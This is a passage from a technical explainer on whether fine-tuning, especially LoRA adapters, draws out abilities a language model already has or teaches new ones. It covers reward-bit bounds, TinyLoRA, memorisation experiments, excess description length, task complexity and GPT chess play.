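bits. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and nothing when it always fails. One of the lab's runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each, which makes 320,000 grades and at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter's 3 million trainable numbers were almost ten times as many.

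The lab did the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training a base model with reinforcement learning. The training used about 5.3 million graded answers, so the grades supplied at most 5.3 million bits, and the lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. If so, a fairly small file could hold the difference between a base model and a strong reasoning model, though producing that file would still take the long training run.

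The lab acknowledges that the argument covers only policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, which learn from a single final grade per answer. Other methods could learn more from each answer.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested the argument directly. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on a small Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. On three-digit addition, both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 95%. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples under supervised fine-tuning, and about 57 under GRPO. The GRPO figure is above zero because the update makes the whole text of a rewarded answer more likely, and the model was already producing most of the right answers.

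Then they hid random codes in the training data as answers to questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit codes. GRPO stored none of it. The model never produced an eight-digit code by chance, and it guessed the two-digit codes too rarely for the rewards to have much effect.

If a customer tunes a model with only right-or-wrong grades, and it then reliably states a long, specific fact that was not in the prompts, evaluators can infer that the fact was almost certainly in the weights already. They could not infer this if the customer had used supervised fine-tuning on answers that contain the fact.

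### Thirteen trained numbers

Ordinary LoRA cannot go below rank 1. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below it with a variant they call TinyLoRA:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V are the strongest parts of W's singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces ordered by size. Morris and colleagues kept the top two pieces in their main experiments. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the values v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices share. The update can therefore only recombine directions that are already among the strongest in W.

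Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, scored 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts, as one would expect if imitation requires a model to absorb more information.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two untuned scores for the same model. The score is 76% in the text, which makes the gain from training 13 numbers 15 percentage points, but 88.2% in a results table, which makes the gain under 4 points. The table also lists 76.0% as the untuned score of a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion weights, so the text may give that model's score by mistake, though a different prompt could also explain the discrepancy.

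Whichever is right, 13 numbers of 16 bits each come to 208 bits, enough to store about 31 two-digit answers, and GSM8K has thousands of problems. The training program and the random matrices contain no mathematical knowledge. The tuned model therefore solves new problems almost entirely with what was already in its weights, which makes this experiment one of the clearest examples of elicitation.

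Training 13 numbers raised the model's MATH500 score from 64.6% to 74.6%, but this does not show that the ability had been hard to reach. A better prompt might have produced most of the gain. Qwen's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists a score of 75.5% for the untuned model on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes, though the comparison is loose because the questions and prompts differ. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that tuning changed only the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer.

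Other models do not respond as Qwen does. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained numbers, and it needed about 500 to reach 85%. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that the smallest TinyLoRA adapters changed the accuracy of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models by at most 1.9 points on its two main tests. The DeepSeek model gained only about 2 points even from ordinary LoRA, so a lack of trainable numbers did not limit its improvement.

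A model's size may matter as much as its family. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues expect that a handful of trained parameters could be enough to tune models with trillions of parameters for many tasks. No one has published such a test on a closed frontier model.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) started with models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a rank-32 adapter on each base model to match the reinforcement-trained model's probabilities on 100 randomly chosen problems. In all four pairs of models, the base model with its adapter equalled the reinforcement-trained model's accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K. The probabilities at every token carry much more information than 100 final answers would, but 100 problems can't cover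 school mathematics, so the adapter must have relied on methods the base model already had.

### Adapters that store new knowledge

Tan and colleagues tested whether a LoRA adapter can store information the frozen model lacks, or only locate abilities it already has, by training adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. Random sequences have no pattern to predict, so any improvement in predicting them must come from storage.

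On a small test model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable number, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. They stored at least as much when the frozen model underneath was untrained, with random weights, once the researchers let training adjust the overall scale of its output, so storage does not depend on the base model knowing anything. The researchers estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. A Breton dictionary of 50,000 word pairs, at a generous 100 bits per pair, would need 5 million bits.

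Ordinary training fills much less of that space. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters of rank 2 to 1024 on invented names and phone numbers, and on statements that contradict what models learn in pretraining, such as "Paris is in Italy". The adapters stored both kinds of information. Higher ranks stored more, and at any fixed rank performance dropped as the number of items grew.

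The drop came surprisingly early. The longest lists in that test had 20,000 tokens, which can carry at most about 340,000 bits, while a rank-2 adapter on all the main matrices of an 8-billion-weight model has about 6 million trainable numbers. The cause must be something other than raw capacity, probably how well the training procedure stores facts in the adapter.

The form of the data also made a large difference. Back and colleagues trained adapters on recent research papers, then had an AI model grade answers to questions about the papers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.2 after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on questions and answers about the same papers, which contained only about 50% more text. If a customer uploads raw documents and sees little improvement, that is therefore better evidence about the format of the data than about the model.

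News is a more natural test, because a model can't know about events after its pretraining data ended. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models more pretraining on web pages from after that date and tested them on questions from daily news (*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*). They scored the answers with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model gains little by always choosing the most common one. On later events, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.484 before the extra training and 0.540 after full training. LoRA reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. On earlier events, all four versions scored between 0.530 and 0.537, so the improvement was specific to the new period.

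The two adapters recovered 73% and 89% of the gain from full training. The gap between the rank-256 adapter and full training is too small to interpret, since repeating the full training changed the score by 0.015. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning particular facts. Across the six models in the study, full training raised scores by an average of 0.043 on the main set of later events and 0.028 on events reported after the last training page. Part of the gain may therefore have been more current general background knowledge, though that was also new to the models.

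Results published two years earlier were less favorable to LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of text or instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on question–answer pairs. They tested programming with HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and mathematics with GSM8K.

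| Training | Test | Best score with LoRA, rank 256 | Best score with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Instruction tuning on code | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Instruction tuning on mathematics | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, the gap widened as the models saw more data, which is consistent with an adapter running out of capacity. In instruction tuning, LoRA caught up, but for code it needed a high rank. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. Öncel and colleagues used about 6 billion tokens of general educational text and the full gain was small, so their adapters had less to learn. The two studies are compatible if LoRA falls behind only when there is a lot to learn.

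Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA damaged the model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning did. After continued pretraining on code, the rank-256 model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and general knowledge, compared with 54.5% for the fully tuned model. Keeping those abilities helps an evaluator who wants to test several of them in one tuned model, but LoRA doesn't guarantee this. Shuttleworth and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning at high learning rates.

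### Multi-step procedures

LoRA's worst result comes from tasks that require following a procedure. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) wrote flowcharts for three customer service tasks: booking travel, fixing problems with Zoom, and handling insurance claims. The first two had 14 steps each and the third had 55. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote thousands of sample conversations that followed the flowcharts, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on these conversations without showing them the flowcharts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played the customer in 200 new conversations per test and rated how well the tuned model followed the procedure, on a scale from 1 to 5.

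| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (3-billion-weight model) | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support (8-billion-weight model) | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims (8-billion-weight model) | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The travel models with adapters finished at least 95% of their conversations, but they did so by skipping decisions or failing to collect information they needed. A second judge, GPT-4.1, also scored full fine-tuning higher in every comparison, but by smaller margins. For insurance at rank 128, it gave LoRA 3.33 and full fine-tuning 4.17.

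Dennis and colleagues blame the rank limit. They split the update that full fine-tuning had made to each matrix, W_tuned − W, into rank-1 pieces. In the travel model, the average effective rank, roughly the number of directions an update makes substantial use of, was 888. The 128 largest pieces accounted for only 42.5% of the update's squared size. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, no matrix of rank 128 can come closer to the full update than the sum of those pieces, so no rank-128 adapter could have reproduced even half of the update's squared size. Across all three procedures, the effective rank ranged from 761 to 1,026, and the 128 largest pieces accounted for 43% to 51% of the squared size.

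The calculation is correct, but its result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. An adapter can do the task with any update that works, even if it doesn't copy the full one. Biderman and colleagues had seen the same thing in continued pretraining, where full fine-tuning produced updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. They pointed out that this does not rule out a low-rank solution.

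Other details are evidence against the explanation that the adapter simply had too little capacity. In the travel task, scores fell as the rank rose, although the added capacity should have eased any shortage. The rank-128 adapter had 104 million trainable numbers for 1,912 training conversations. The rank-32 adapter predicted unseen conversations better than the fully tuned model, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89. Dennis and colleagues take this to mean that the adapter had learned the surface features of the conversations but not the underlying procedure, and that more training or another learning rate would not have helped.

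That may be right, but they tried only one learning rate for LoRA. They also set α to twice the rank, so the factor α/r stayed at 2 for every adapter. In Thinking Machines Lab's analysis, the best learning rate stays roughly the same across ranks because this factor shrinks as the rank rises. A rate that suited rank 16 may have been too high for rank 128. The adapters also trained for 20 passes through the data, although the rank-32 adapter's loss on unseen conversations was lowest after three. A fairer test would tune these settings for each rank and include models other than Qwen.

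Even with those doubts, LoRA produced a poor agent from the same starting weights and data that the other method turned into a competent one. An evaluator who had tried only LoRA might have concluded that the model could not learn to handle an insurance claim.

### What the size of an adapter can settle

LoRA therefore tends to draw out abilities the model already has rather than add new ones. The strength of this tendency depends on the rank, the data and the length of training. A short run on a few hundred examples will mostly redirect existing abilities, because the examples contain little else to learn, but a long run at rank 128 on billions of tokens of news can add knowledge that the model could not have had before.

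When a closed model improves after fine-tuning, a customer can conclude from the adapter's size that training drew out an existing ability only if the adapter is as tiny as TinyLoRA's. At 2 bits per trainable number, even a rank-1 adapter with 3 million of them could store 6 million bits, enough for the Breton dictionary. The training data usually limits how much new information a customer's run can add, so the customer can better judge where an ability came from by considering how much those examples could have taught.

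## Telling a surfaced ability from a taught one

Test scores cannot show whether a tuned model could already use Breton before tuning or learned it from the customer's examples. Finding out requires evidence about how the weights changed, how few parameters had to change, or how quickly the loss fell during training. Of these, a customer of a closed service normally sees only the loss.

### Wrappers around old abilities

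In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small models that they had trained to have particular abilities. They pretrained one model to count how often a given letter appears in a string, nearly always the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some runs, they gave every fine-tuning string exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one. The model learned this shortcut, doing well on new strings with the same pattern and badly on strings without it. It also no longer gave correct counts of *a*.

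However, the model could still count a's. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and made the model worse at its new task. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's intermediate values, could also still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had left the old ability almost unchanged beneath a thin "wrapper".

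Another of their experiments used only training, so it is closer to what a customer can do. The team trained models to write short, simple stories, some of them with plot twists, and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. Next they trained the models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Three of the models started this last stage at the same level:

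| Model | Stories with a twist at the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out at a higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained out at a lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models started at the same level and finished close together, but those that had once written twists improved sooner. Every percentage in the table is consistent with a count out of 16 stories, so the gaps after 30 steps may be only a few stories. The loss is stronger evidence, because in the models that had once written twists it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

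The speed of improvement is informative only when compared with that of a model that never had the skill. In the letter-counting experiments, some models needed 100 to 1,000 steps to recover the ability to count the letter a, and others needed about 3,000. A model that had never learned to count a needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Without that comparison, someone who saw a model improve over 3,000 steps could not have told whether it was recovering the skill or learning it for the first time.

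Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at learning rates 10 and 100 times lower than in pretraining, and the higher rate changed the old abilities more. Post-training a commercial model is a much heavier intervention than teaching a toy model to count occurrences of b, and it may do more than add a wrapper.

### How few numbers have to change

If an ability is already in the weights, a very small change should be enough to bring it out. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, the TinyLoRA study, relied on this idea. An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), applied it more generally. It trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned copy this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands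 closed 95%. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

The researchers fitted the results with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. With N for the number of trained parameters, N₅₀ for the number that closes half the gap, and s for steepness, one such curve is

share of gap closed = 1 / (1 + (N₅₀/N)^s)

Suppose 100 parameters close half the gap and 10,000 close 95% of it. On the curve, 1,000 parameters would then close about 81%. The first 100 parameters close more of the gap than the next 9,900, which add only 45 percentage points.

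As with TinyLoRA, the trained numbers are too few to hold the ability themselves. A hundred of them at 16 bits each come to 1,600 bits, about 200 characters of plain text. But 50% is the top of the reported range, and some tasks needed more parameters to get that far. The counts are also upper bounds, because fewer parameters might have been enough if they had been chosen better.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) turns the idea into a test for one suspected behaviour. The tester trains a random fraction p of a model's parameters for 100 steps and scores the model every 10 steps. The tester then divides each score by that of a copy trained for the same number of steps with all its parameters:

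R = e(M_t,p) / e(M_t,1)

Here e is the score and M_t,p is the model after t steps of training on the fraction p. The tester repeats the procedure on control models of similar size that probably lack the behaviour, and on control behaviours. For example, a suspect model that scores 60 with 0.1% of its parameters trained and 80 with all of them trained has an R of 60/80, or 0.75. If a control model scores 10 and 80, its R is only 0.125, and the suspect model probably had some of the ability before this training.

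The ratio uses whole scores rather than improvements, so a model that scored 60 before any training would also get an R of 0.75, even if training 0.1% of its parameters had added nothing. The tester therefore also needs to check the starting score.

These methods require control over which parameters to train. A customer can at most choose an adapter size, and even a rank-1 adapter can have millions of trainable parameters.

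### Counting the bits a run takes in

Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model takes from its training data, without limiting how many weights can change. They call this measure excess description length (EDL).

By a result from coding theory, if two people share a model that gives an answer probability p, one can send the other that answer in about −log₂ p bits, so less likely answers take more bits. This is the same quantity as the model's cross-entropy loss on the answer.

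Suppose Alice has n prompts with their answers, and Bob has only the prompts. Both have the same model and the same training program. Alice sends Bob the first answer, which costs as many bits as the model's loss on it. They each train their copy on that example, so the copies stay identical. Alice then uses the updated model to send the second answer, and so on. By the end, Bob can build the same fine-tuned model as Alice, and she has sent

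MDL = ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)

bits. MDL stands for minimum description length, and θ₁ means the weights after training on one example. Each loss in the sum comes from just before the model trains on that example. If Alice and Bob go over the data again, she has nothing more to send, so later passes add nothing to the sum.

Some of those bits did nothing to improve the model. Even the finished model can't predict every answer perfectly. On new examples of the same kind it has an average loss, L_test, so sending n new answers with it would cost n × L_test bits. Donoway and colleagues subtract this amount:

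EDL = MDL − n × L_test

They use new examples so that memorised answers don't count. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach, which is usually unknown. EDL requires only the losses from the first pass through the data and one final test.

Suppose the loss falls from 2 bits per example to 0.2 over a run of 1,000 examples. If it stays at 2 for the first ten examples and then drops to 0.2, Alice sends 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.2 = 218 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 leaves an EDL of 18 bits. If the loss falls evenly over the whole run, it averages 1.1 bits, so Alice sends 1,100 bits and the EDL is about 900. Both runs start and end at the same loss, but the model took in 50 times as much information in the slow one.

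No one has set a number of bits at which elicitation ends and teaching begins, so neither 18 nor 900 means much alone. Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. If the customer had used only the first 10 or 100 examples, the invented run would have given these figures:

| Examples used | EDL with a sudden fall | Per example | EDL with an even fall | Per example |
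|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 bits | 1.8 | 0.1 bits | 0.01 |
| 100 | 18 bits | 0.18 | 9 bits | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 18 bits | 0.018 | 900 bits | 0.9 |

In elicitation, the first few examples produce nearly all the improvement, so EDL per example falls from the start, whereas in teaching it can rise for a long time before it falls.

The rise is easiest to see in a task made of many separate pieces. Suppose a model has to learn K Breton words. Each word costs Δ bits more until the model has seen it once, and learning one word does not help with the others. After n examples drawn at random, Donoway and colleagues' formula gives

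EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 1,000 words and 8 bits per word, 100 examples give an EDL of about 37 bits, or 0.37 bits per example. The model still fails on most new questions at that point, so L_test is high and subtracting it removes nearly all the bits Alice sent. EDL per example peaks at about 2.4 bits after about 1,790 examples. By 10,000 examples it falls to 0.8 bits, because nearly every example repeats a word the model has already learned.

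A customer who stopped after 100 examples could easily mistake the EDL of 37 bits for evidence of elicitation. The EDL is small, but the model has learned only about 95 of the 1,000 words and has hardly improved. A small EDL is evidence of elicitation only if the model also does much better on new questions.

### Random answers, decisive examples and rare skills

If someone shuffles the answers to 1,000 four-option quiz questions, each answer takes 2 bits to encode, and nothing in the data helps to predict the next. A model can memorise all 1,000 answers, but its loss on new questions is still 2 bits each, so its EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0. Donoway and colleagues recommend this test as a check on the method. If the EDL is well above zero, something is wrong, such as training questions reappearing in the test set.

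Too much training can also make EDL negative. A model that has memorised random answers may assign high probability to wrong answers on new questions, which raises its loss above 2 bits. The final loss should therefore come from the point in training where held-out loss was lowest.

EDL excludes whatever does not carry over to new examples, so it can be near zero even after a run that stored a lot of information. Tan and colleagues got an adapter to store most of the information in a set of random user codes. Those codes would add little to EDL, because one user's code doesn't help predict another's. A low EDL therefore shows only that the model learned little general information from the data, not that it learned nothing.

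At the other extreme, one example can be decisive. Suppose a model gives equal weight to eight rules that might govern a task. For the next question, seven of them predict "no" and one predicts "yes". If the correct answer is "yes", it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and leaves only one rule. Later answers need no more bits, so the EDL of the whole run is 3 bits, however many examples follow. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of case to explain how a capable model can improve greatly after one demonstration, which only has to identify which of the abilities the model already has is the one the task calls for.

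EDL can also miss an important skill if few test questions need it. A rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.02 bits. An evaluator who cares about such a skill should build the training and test sets around it.

### Format learning can look like an ability

Suppose every demonstration ends with a sentence such as "The answer is 37", while the untuned model tends to discuss the problem. At first, the number takes 6 bits to encode. The fixed words take 12 bits in each of the first 20 examples and none after that, because the model has learned them. This adds 20 × 12 = 240 bits to EDL, all at the start of the run, even if the model gets no better at finding the number. Measured accuracy may also jump, because a marking program that looks for "The answer is" had been rejecting correct answers in other forms.

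A model learns a task's format quickly even when it learns the ability slowly, so fine-tuning that teaches a new ability can look like elicitation at first. According to Donoway and colleagues, EDL per example may fall while the model learns the format, then rise as it begins to learn the task. A customer with only a small dataset might run out of examples before seeing the rise.

Donoway and colleagues suggest computing the loss only on the tokens that carry the answer. Another remedy is to teach the format before measuring, through instructions, examples in the prompt or separate training. A customer can get most of the benefit by making the answer in each demonstration as bare as possible, such as "37" with no sentence around it.

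The results from training 10 to 100 parameters are open to the same doubt. The models were already pretrained, so training those few parameters probably closed some of the gap by getting them to answer in the expected form. This would still be elicitation, but a good prompt might have brought out the same ability without any training.

### Why the training settings matter

EDL can change with the training settings even when the model and data stay the same. In the invented run, a lower learning rate might spread the sudden fall over 100 examples instead of ten. EDL would then be 180 bits instead of 18, although the model had the same ability before training.

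Batch size also affects EDL. Training programs normally process a whole batch of examples before they update the weights, so every answer in the first batch is sent with the untrained model. With batches of 64, the invented run could not have an EDL below 64 × 1.8, or about 115 bits, even if a single example would have been enough. The order of the examples adds noise too, so repeating a run with the data in a different order is worthwhile.

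Donoway and colleagues do not consider this dependence a defect, because some training procedures do extract information more efficiently than others. But it means that two tasks or models can be compared fairly only under the same settings. It also makes a high EDL weaker evidence than a low one. A large improvement from few bits is hard to explain unless the ability was already there, while a slow run that uses many bits may be due to teaching or just to poor settings.

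### Tests on models with known histories

Donoway and colleagues' paper is theoretical, but it previews experiments on open models with 1 to 14 billion weights from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families. In the most useful of these, the researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before measuring EDL on a task that needed that skill, so they knew which result to expect. Teaching the skill first reduced the information the task required by a factor of 10 to 100, and EDL per example fell as the dataset grew instead of rising.

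*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) appears to be the full account of these experiments. It covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from one example were often enough to unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

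In the previewed results, elicitation and teaching also differ in when LoRA adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning. For elicitation, this happened once EDL passed roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable number, and for teaching, only above about 1 bit. Adapters can store 2 bits or more per number, so storage alone doesn't explain the low limit for elicitation, and Donoway and colleagues leave its cause open. The difference is of little use to customers, because an adapter with 3 million trainable numbers would reach the bottom of the elicitation range only at an EDL of 30,000 bits, far more than that of a typical small job.

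The experiments are convincing for clear cases, in which a model either had a skill or lacked it. But a commercial model fine-tuned on Breton may already have half the vocabulary and little of the grammar. Its EDL per example could fall, rise and fall again, and nobody has shown how to tell from such a curve how much of the skill the model already had and how much it learned.

### The shortest program that does the task

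Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use a broader measure that covers prompting as well as training. They ask how long the shortest computer program is that reaches a score of δ on a task T, if the program can use the model's weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

If a very short program P is enough, nearly everything else must come from the weights. According to the hypothesis in the paper's title, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly selects how it presents them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate this as the claim that many tasks need only a short program with a pretrained model but would need a long one without it.

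No one can compute the true minimum, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest at each score. Some programs contained a prompt with examples, some contained training examples that the program used to fine-tune the model, and others contained a finished LoRA adapter. The researchers compressed the training examples as Alice does, encoding each batch with the model trained on the earlier batches. They did not count standard software libraries toward a program's length.

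They tested base models on school mathematics (GSM8K), English–French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows rules such as avoiding commas. The BLEU score in the table measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

| Base model | Result | Length of program |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3, 32 billion weights | 72.2% on GSM8K | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) |
| Olmo3, 7 billion weights | Translation up from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) |
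| Olmo3, 7 billion weights | Its best GSM8K score, 67.6% | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo3, 7 billion weights | Its best IFEval score, 68.5% | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion weights | Its best GSM8K score, 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |

Without such programs, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. In the half-kilobyte programs, the script takes up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits for the examples that raised the 32-billion-weight model to 72.2%.

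The 6.2-gigabyte program at the other end is about as long as a complete copy of the fine-tuned model, whose three billion 16-bit weights take up 6 gigabytes, so its length doesn't measure how much information SmolLM3 had to learn. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the training data for that task at 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should reach the same score with about 4 megabytes, so the realistic contrast is between kilobytes and megabytes.

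Pretraining made the scores possible. The researchers could get an untrained 7-billion-weight Olmo3 to only 1.1% on GSM8K. Post-training then made high scores reachable with short programs. In the released versions of Olmo3 and SmolLM3, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, hardly affected the score. Post-training also raised the scores, in SmolLM3's case from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. But the developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so some of the change may come from practice on these tasks.

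Fine-tuning a closed model may therefore bring out little if the developer has already trained it for the task. An ability that post-training did not target may be no easier to reach than it was in the base model. With programs of 100,000 bits, the base versions of SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo3 were still far below their best scores. A customer's few hundred demonstrations supply about that much information at most, so fine-tuning on them might bring out only part of an ability that the weights could support.

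Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled dividing line between a short program and a long one, so their measure shows how accessible an ability is but doesn't sort abilities into surfaced and taught. Their lengths are also upper bounds on what a task needs. Failing to find a half-kilobyte program for a task doesn't prove that the model had to learn the ability, since there may be one that nobody has tried.

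### What a customer can compute from the loss figures

EDL is the most practical of these measures for an outsider. A service that reports the training loss at every step, and the loss on a separate validation file, supplies what the formula needs. Services usually give the loss as an average per token, in natural-logarithm units. With n for the number of examples and m for the average number of tokens in an answer, the customer can estimate

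EDL ≈ n × m × (average training loss in the first pass − final validation loss) / ln 2

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts the result to bits. Suppose a job uses 500 examples with 20-token answers, the training loss averages 0.30 over the first pass, and the final validation loss is 0.25. EDL is then 10,000 × 0.05 / 0.693, or about 720 bits. A change of 0.01 in either loss would move the result by 144 bits, so rounding the losses or using a small validation file can noticeably affect the estimate. The estimate also depends on the service computing both losses the same way, on the answers alone. If the service includes the prompts or smooths the training curve, the figure may be badly off.

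One such number is weak evidence of where an ability came from. A customer could learn more by running the job with 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples and checking whether EDL per example falls from the start. The learning rate and batch size have to stay the same across runs, which is impossible if the service adjusts them to the size of the dataset. It would also help to run reference tasks under the same settings. A model has to be taught an invented vocabulary, so that task would show how EDL per example changes when the service teaches something new. A job with shuffled answers should have an EDL near zero.

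If EDL per example falls steadily, the model gets much better at new questions, and the answers contain hardly any format to learn, the customer has good evidence that the ability was already in the released weights. If EDL per example rises, that suggests fine-tuning taught the ability, though a learning rate that is too low can make elicitation look slower than it is.

The customer can't use the other methods, because they can't delete neurons, fit a probe to the model's intermediate values or train a hundred chosen parameters, and they seldom have a matching model that is known to lack the ability. Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning only, so it does not apply to a reinforcement fine-tuning job. A low EDL can show that an ability was already in the released weights, but only someone with earlier copies of the model could find out whether it came from pretraining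 or from the developer's later training.

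## Chess as a test of what fine-tuning recovers from chat models

In September 2023, users noticed that one of OpenAI's closed models played chess well while the company's chat models played badly. The chat models might have had the same skill without showing it, and customers could test this by fine-tuning one of them. Chess suits such a test because software can check whether a move is legal, and a chess-playing program can grade how good it is.

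### A completion model that could play

Elo ratings measure a chess player's strength by predicting results. With 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, a player rated R can expect an average score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R)/400))

against an opponent rated R_opp. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *LLM CHESS*, a later test of language models. Equal players can expect 0.5, and a player 400 points ahead about 0.91. Ratings are relative to a pool of opponents, so figures from different websites and engines are only roughly comparable.

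Slatton (2023) first tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, hoping for a rating of about 1,000. GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even when the prompts described the board and asked for step-by-step reasoning. On 18 September Slatton tried gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had just released, and estimated its rating at around 1,800. It beat level 4 of the engine Stockfish, which Slatton rated at 1,700, and lost respectably to level 5, rated at 2,000. Another programmer in the same discussion had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and got a similar rating. About 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal.

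The new model was a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. A chat model receives a conversation divided into turns and writes the assistant's next turn. OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, so it was not a base model, but customers could still use it like one.

*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes how to get a language model to play chess. The prompt imitates a file in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual text format for recording games. It has a header with the players' names and ratings, followed by numbered moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The model predicts the text that comes next, and a small program reads the move from it. Carlini's header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. The model played several thousand moves over a few dozen games without making an illegal one, even though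 many of the games reached positions that had never occurred online.

The model was continuing game records, though, rather than trying to win. When Carlini played a joke opening that brings White's king out on the second move, the model copied the joke. Carlini also gave it chess puzzles in two versions, one that reached the board through the moves of the real game and one that reached the same board through legal but absurd moves. The model did only half as well after the absurd moves. Those moves may have led it to imitate weak players, or it may have lost track of the pieces. The route to a position makes no such difference to an ordinary chess engine.

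### Chess games in OpenAI's training data

In December 2023, OpenAI disclosed in an appendix to its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, all by players rated 1,800 or higher.

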